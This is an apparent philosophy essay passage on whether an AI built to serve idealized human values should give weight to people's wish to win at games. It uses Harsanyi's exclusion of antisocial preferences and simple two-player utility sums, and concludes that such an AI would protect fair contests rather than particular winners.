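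Irina may not be making a mistake of that kind. Carlsmith's third problem is passivity. A person can't spend her whole life trying to work out who she would become, because she also has to make herself into someone. If careful reflection could lead Irina either way, at some point she has to choose between another year of full-time training and a place at medical school, and what she wants ten years later will depend partly on that choice.

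## What a target built from idealized values should protect

Ruth's wish to win at tennis did well on every test of reflection, and Irina's wish to be the best player in the world did well on some. According to premise 5, an idealized-values target should protect whatever survives reflection. The economist John Harsanyi accepted a very similar target but denied that it should protect everything that survives. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he argued that morality should serve people's "true preferences", roughly what they would want after informed reflection. But he would have ignored sadism, envy, resentment and malice even in people whose true preferences included them. He thought our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of malice.

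A sadist who would remain a sadist after any amount of thought is a counterexample to premise 5 as stated. The premise might still hold for the wish to win. An AI's designers could leave that wish out of the target, as Harsanyi does with malice, or count it like any other wish. They could also have the AI protect the games in which people try to win, without taking sides on who wins.

### Whether rivalry belongs with envy and malice

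Harsanyi doesn't seem to have thought of the wish to win as antisocial. He listed winning a game, along with having a good job and solving a problem, among the things people may want for their own sake and not for the pleasure they bring. But he gave no test for deciding which preferences to leave out. He thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarians, and he left the problem for another occasion.

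According to Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, people with such preferences are willing to make others worse off even when they have to give something up to do it. The chess player goes to some trouble to beat her friend, but whether she makes him worse off depends on the comparison. He is worse off than if he had won, but better off than if she had stayed at home, provided he enjoys the game enough to make up for losing. A spiteful person would want to hurt him even if he got nothing out of the game.

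Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, argues that people can envy only those to whom they feel inferior, and criticizes an economic model that allows for "advantageous envy". If he is right, a champion who wants to stay ahead of everyone isn't envious, and neither are two friends who think of themselves as equals. Irina does look up at the world champion, so she could be envious. One test is how she would feel if the champion fell ill and could never play well again. An envious rival would be relieved. Irina would have lost the opponent she most wanted to beat, but she would also be one place nearer the top, and might be ashamed of noticing that.

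Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) excludes more than malice from the social total. It also leaves out "external preferences", which are roughly preferences about how things go for other people. The chess player's wish is about her own evening, but it can't come true unless her friend loses, and Harsanyi doesn't discuss mixed cases like this. A football fan's wish is more clearly external. If a hundred million people want Brazil to win, their wishes wouldn't count in favor of Brazil winning, although their enjoyment of the match would still count. That seems right, since nobody thinks a team ought to win because it has more supporters.

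An AI whose target leaves out the wish to win might still let people compete, but never help them. Harsanyi similarly thought he had no right to forcibly stop an alcoholic from drinking, but no duty to buy him another drink either. If the AI managed much of the world, though, neglect could be enough to end a sport. For example, an AI that gave no weight to competitive tennis might convert every tennis court to another use.

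### Adding up a game

Suppose instead that the AI counts the wish to win like any other. Let each of two players value winning at 1, suffer *c* from losing, and value a good contest at *g*. The winner gets 1 + *g*, the loser gets *g* − *c*, and the total is

(1 + g) + (g − c) = 1 − c + 2g.

The total is the same whoever wins, so the AI can't increase it by choosing the winner. But the AI can easily reduce the total by interfering, because that makes the game worse for both players. If losing hurts twice as much as winning pleases, so that *c* is 2, and *g* is 1, the total is 1. If the AI whispers moves to one player and this makes the contest worthless, the total drops to −1.

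The contest is better than two quiet evenings at home if 1 − c + 2g is more than zero, so *g* must be more than (c − 1)/2, or 0.5 when *c* is 2. The loser does better than he would have done at home only if *g* is more than *c*, and in this example he ends the evening on −1. Evenly matched friends who play every week still gain an average of 0.5 each per evening. Two strangers who meet once can't even things out later, so the loser has to be content with having taken a fair risk.

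The sum changes if one player cares far more about winning. Suppose the chess player values winning at 9 and her friend still values it at 1. The total is 9 if she wins and 1 if he does, so an honest game between equals is worth 5 on average. If the AI fixes the game in her favour and ruins the contest, *g* falls to zero, but the total is still 9 − 2, or 7, so an AI that simply added up wishes would fix the game.

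This sum includes the 9 she assigned to beating her friend, but she hasn't beaten him. Without the 9, only his disappointment remains, and the total is −2. Harsanyi also had a reason to object to the policy. He thought that when we consider breaking a promise, we should ask what would happen if everyone knew that the rules allowed it. People would trust promises less and do less for one another based on them. If everyone knew that an AI gave wins to whoever wanted them most, results would mean little, and players would have a reason to work up their desire to win before every game.

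In an honest contest, a player who cares more can already train harder. An AI could help her train and offer her friend the same help. If he would rather spend his evenings on something else, she will probably win more often, and neither has grounds for complaint.

Someone may also care more about winning because losing hurts him more. Colin, who feels worthless for days after a defeat at squash, might suffer 10 from losing, while his opponent would suffer 2. If they are equally likely to win, the loser suffers 6 on average, and the total is 1 − 6 + 2, or −3. Letting Colin win every time would raise the total to 1, but his self-respect would depend on a sham. It would be better to help him stop needing to win, which he already wishes he could do, or to find him something else to play in the meantime.

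A stricter view than Harsanyi's gives moral weight only to preferences that aren't positional. The sum seems to support this, since it is the same whichever of two equally keen players wins. We could leave out the 1 for winning and keep *c*, because misery matters whatever causes it. The total is then 2g − c, which is zero in the original example, so a game that was just worth playing becomes no better or worse than not playing.

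The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests a less drastic way to decide what to count in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). He points out that if we count people's concern for others' welfare as well as that welfare itself, we count the same welfare more than once. He would leave out the bare concern but include the happiness people get from seeing others happy. A similar rule for rivalry would include the winner's delight and the loser's misery, and leave out only the fact that one of them got what she wanted.

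Even if positional wishes have no weight of their own, the AI can't ignore them, because *g* depends on them. Two people who don't care who wins will usually have a dull game of tennis. So an AI that gave weight only to Ruth's enjoyment of a good match would still have to leave her free to want to win it. Irina would fare much worse under the strict view, because her wish to be the best would count only insofar as it led her to play good chess.

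### Protecting the game and not the winner

Yudkowsky asks for an outcome in which people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The two friends' wishes to win interfere, but both want a good game, so his proposal gives an AI more reason to look after the game than to favour either player. He also thinks an AI should need much less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer everybody towards one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He says this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. So an AI should be slow to abolish contests that depend on the wish to win, even if we aren't sure that the wish would survive reflection.

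To keep *g* high in the sum, players in such contests need honest results and willing opponents who really try. If a player suspects that her opponent is going easy on her or that someone has bribed the umpire, she may stop enjoying the match even if her suspicion is false. So an AI would have to keep contests honest and give players good reason to believe that they are.

Players also need fair matching. If a player wins with probability *p*, he gets *p* from winning on average, loses (1 − p)c from defeats, and gets *g* either way. He does better than staying at home only if

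p > (c − g) / (1 + c).

With *c* at 2 and *g* at 1, he has to win more than one game in three. Ignoring draws, the Elo formula gives him that chance against an opponent rated about 120 points above him. If losing is only half as bad for him, so that *c* is 1, the right-hand side is zero and he can happily play anyone who gives him a good game. Matching players by rating alone would ignore how much they mind losing. Some people are glad to lose to a master, while others can hardly bear to lose to their equals. Handicaps such as the extra stones in Go can help.

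All these comparisons assume that a player can choose not to play. If she can't, a bad contest may go on for years, and nobody can infer from her presence that she wants to be there. Choosing for herself also has some value. Harsanyi assigns free choice its own value, *V*, and holds that people may choose a worse outcome as long as *V* makes up the difference. Suppose an AI could pick the chess player's opponents so well that her evenings were worth 3, whereas the opponents she finds for herself make them worth 2.5. If *V* is at least 0.5, finding her own opponents is at least as good.

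Finally, the target has to limit what a player can lose outside the game. If the loser also lost his livelihood, *c* might be 20, and by the earlier condition *g* would have to be more than 9.5. But if Hurka is right that many players need something at stake to feel real pressure, the limit can't always be zero. Friends can agree on their own stakes, such as a round of drinks.

Some people would want to risk much more. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* discusses *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people would do if technology had solved all their problems. Bostrom suggests zones without utopia's protection, where a climber who falls into a crevasse could die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she shouts from the crevasse that she regrets her choice, and whether the law should let people enter without a word that summons help. If she is dying in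 a game she no longer wants to play, freedom to leave seems to require rescuing her. But she may have gone there because she thought a climb with rescue available wouldn't count. She could agree in advance to forgo rescue, but she would have to decide before knowing how she would feel after a fall.

Better medicine could make some dangerous contests easier to allow. In 2018, the legal scholar John Danaher argued on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that boxing might not be immoral in a utopia where doctors could quickly undo the damage. Such treatment would reduce *c* without making either boxer try less hard.

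### Wins without losers

Both friends could win every week if each played a machine that lost on purpose. Neither would suffer *c*, and if both still enjoyed the contest, the total would be 2 + 2g, which is 4 in the original example, compared with 1 for an honest game between them. This looks like a much better way to satisfy the wish to win.

It fails if the chess player knows what the machine is doing, because she then has no resistance to overcome and *g* disappears. If she doesn't know, she only thinks she is winning. Harsanyi says that people want success, love and respect "in actual fact", not a fool's paradise. He adds that people who rely on false beliefs make bad decisions. For example, a player who had beaten a hundred machines that let her win might enter a serious tournament and lose every game.

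A program that plays honestly at a lower strength is different, because the player chooses the setting and the program makes the best moves that setting allows. If she wins, she has really beaten it, and no one goes home annoyed. An AI should have no objection to providing such games, and many people play them now. But they aren't a complete substitute for human opponents. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which summarizes his posts on what would make a future worth living in, warns against simplifying people's lives with artificially perfect romantic partners, because dealing with other minds is much of what makes human life complex. Such an opponent would never sulk, cancel or take up a frustrating new opening. If the two friends each stayed home and played one, they would avoid some unpleasant evenings but lose most of what they had in common.

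The same list of laws includes a warning that offering people a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to those who refuse. A chess player who could win at any moment by asking the AI for a move might never ask, but she would have to keep deciding not to. So it isn't enough for the AI to wait until somebody wants its help. The friends might need a way to put the AI out of reach for the evening, as tournament players do with their phones.

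False memories would be another shortcut. The friends could play honestly, and the AI could then make the loser remember having won. Each would believe they had won, and the total would again be 2 + 2g. But as soon as they talked about the game, they would disagree about who had won. The AI would have to change the scoresheet and then correct one of the memories, or keep them from ever discussing the game. The loser would also have no reason to look for his mistake or try to beat his friend the following week.

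People might sometimes ask to be deceived. Harsanyi lets each person's informed preferences determine how much a pleasure based on a false belief is worth, and allows that being mistaken may be desirable in special conditions. Astral Codex Ten imagines a citizen of utopia who spends a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any other life. If the chess player knowingly asked for a false memory of winning a championship on similar terms, that would be her decision, provided nobody else had to share the delusion. But this would give her the feeling of having won, and if she wants to beat her friend, she still has to play him.

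### Contests in a world of plenty

Even a society that could make anything could not let everyone come first in a contest. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) discusses Bostrom's idea of a utopia where people can have virtually anything at once, and gives positional goods, such as first place, as an important exception. Some writers expect people to compete more for such goods as they get richer. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) warns that status competitions could overrun rich societies and make them less peaceful than many assume, but that some of these competitions are worse than others.

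Bostrom draws a similar distinction, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Some competition is a failure of coordination, and everyone would have time for better things if they could all agree to stop. Other competition, such as sport, has intrinsic value and is worth preserving. The two-player sum helps explain the difference. Nobody much enjoys bidding against other families for a house, so *g* is close to zero, and people who need a home can't refuse to take part. With *g* at zero, the total is 1 − c, and the bidders would do better to draw lots if the harm from losing, *c*, is more than 1. A tennis match can leave both players better off, and either can decline to play.

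Danaher is more interested in keeping the pressure of status out of games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that automation threatens human achievement and that one promising response is to retreat into "virtual" worlds. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, a chapter from the same year, describes a life spent largely on games, along with family and friends. He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose. The skills, friendships and frustrations people find in games are still real.

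He considers the objection that people in such a world would use games to win fame and status. He replies that removing economic pressure would be an improvement even if status pressure remained, and that people who were secure might care less about status. As evidence, he points to the amateurs who turn up every week because they love what they do. But a year earlier he had written on his blog that people who didn't have to worry about food and shelter might soon treat status as a need and pursue it just as urgently.

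Amateurs play without any prospect of fame, but most of them have jobs and families that give them standing outside the game, so their example doesn't show how people would take losing if games were nearly all they did. A bad season might then hurt much more than it does now. That risk gives an AI's designers a reason to protect many kinds of activity, including some in which nobody is ranked.

Sport also might not survive perfect knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer imagines a computer that could predict exactly how much anyone will ever lift from their genes and training plan. The Olympic final would then go to whichever of a few genetically lucky people missed the fewest training sessions. If everyone had a robot body, the richest would buy the best one. The reviewer thinks people would end up arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage, and most sporting "talent" would be skill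 at exploiting the rules.

Accurate forecasts are a serious problem for weightlifting, where opponents can't do much to upset them. They are a less serious problem for chess or tennis, where each player responds to the other. A chess player who is forecast to win 76 percent of her games still has to work out how to win tonight's. Robot bodies would make fair matching harder, but organizers could issue identical ones, as some sailing races do with boats. People who like designing robot bodies could have a separate contest.

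Bostrom also thinks an AI could set people engaging tasks even if nobody needed the results. He calls this "artificial purpose", according to Hammerton's (2024) review of his book *Deep Utopia*. Two people who want to beat each other don't need an AI to invent difficulties for them. *31 Laws of Fun* ends by advising novelists that life won't become boringly easy for their characters "so long as they can make things difficult for each other".

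### Players who can't have what they want

An AI can't owe success to everyone who wants to be the best chess player in the world, but it can owe them all a fair chance. That would include good teaching, strong opponents, honest results, and a decent life for anyone who fails. Most of them will still be disappointed, but that wouldn't show that the AI had neglected their wish.

*31 Laws of Fun* suggests making the competition smaller. Our ancestors lived in bands of around fifty, whereas people now compare themselves with billions, and very few can be the best at anything. Splitting a league of a thousand players into twenty leagues of fifty would produce twenty champions instead of one. This only helps people who care about their own league, and forty-nine out of every fifty players still won't win it. It would suit someone who wants to be the best in her town, but Irina wants to be the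 best in the world. She would know that the other nineteen leagues existed unless the AI hid them from her, and that would give her another kind of false victory.

The same list proposes that either people must change so that they don't mind vastly superior minds, or those minds must stay off their playing field. Yudkowsky thinks we should look for changes to the environment before we consider tampering with anyone's emotions. So an AI should leave human championships to humans, and it shouldn't remove Irina's ambition without asking her because she is going to fail. It may help her give up the ambition if she asks.

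It is harder to say what the AI should tell her. Suppose it can predict that she will never rank higher than fortieth. Yudkowsky thinks that telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help them, and the forecast could spoil years of chess that she would have been glad to play. But she may be about to turn down a place at medical school for chess. She should at least be able to get the forecast by asking, and she should know that she can.

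Someone may also want to compete when nobody wants to be their opponent. Suppose Viktor loves a war game that takes eleven hours, and nobody he knows will play it twice. An AI could search the world for other enthusiasts, teach the game to anyone curious, or provide a program that plays it honestly. A neighbour might agree to play if Viktor will play bridge with her in return. People also take up games for each other's sake. A daughter may play cribbage with her father because he misses his old partner, though she gives him a proper game only if she tries to beat him. But nobody owes Viktor eleven hours, and if no one is willing, the AI can't protect his wish by forcing someone to play.

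The target should give even less protection to the wish of a martial artist who looks for cocky beginners to humiliate. He wants someone to suffer. If he wanted only to win, he could fight people at his own level, or find a beginner who would enjoy the lesson. His wish belongs on Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences, however long he has thought about it. The AI needn't help him find such opponents, and it should tell the beginners what they are agreeing to.
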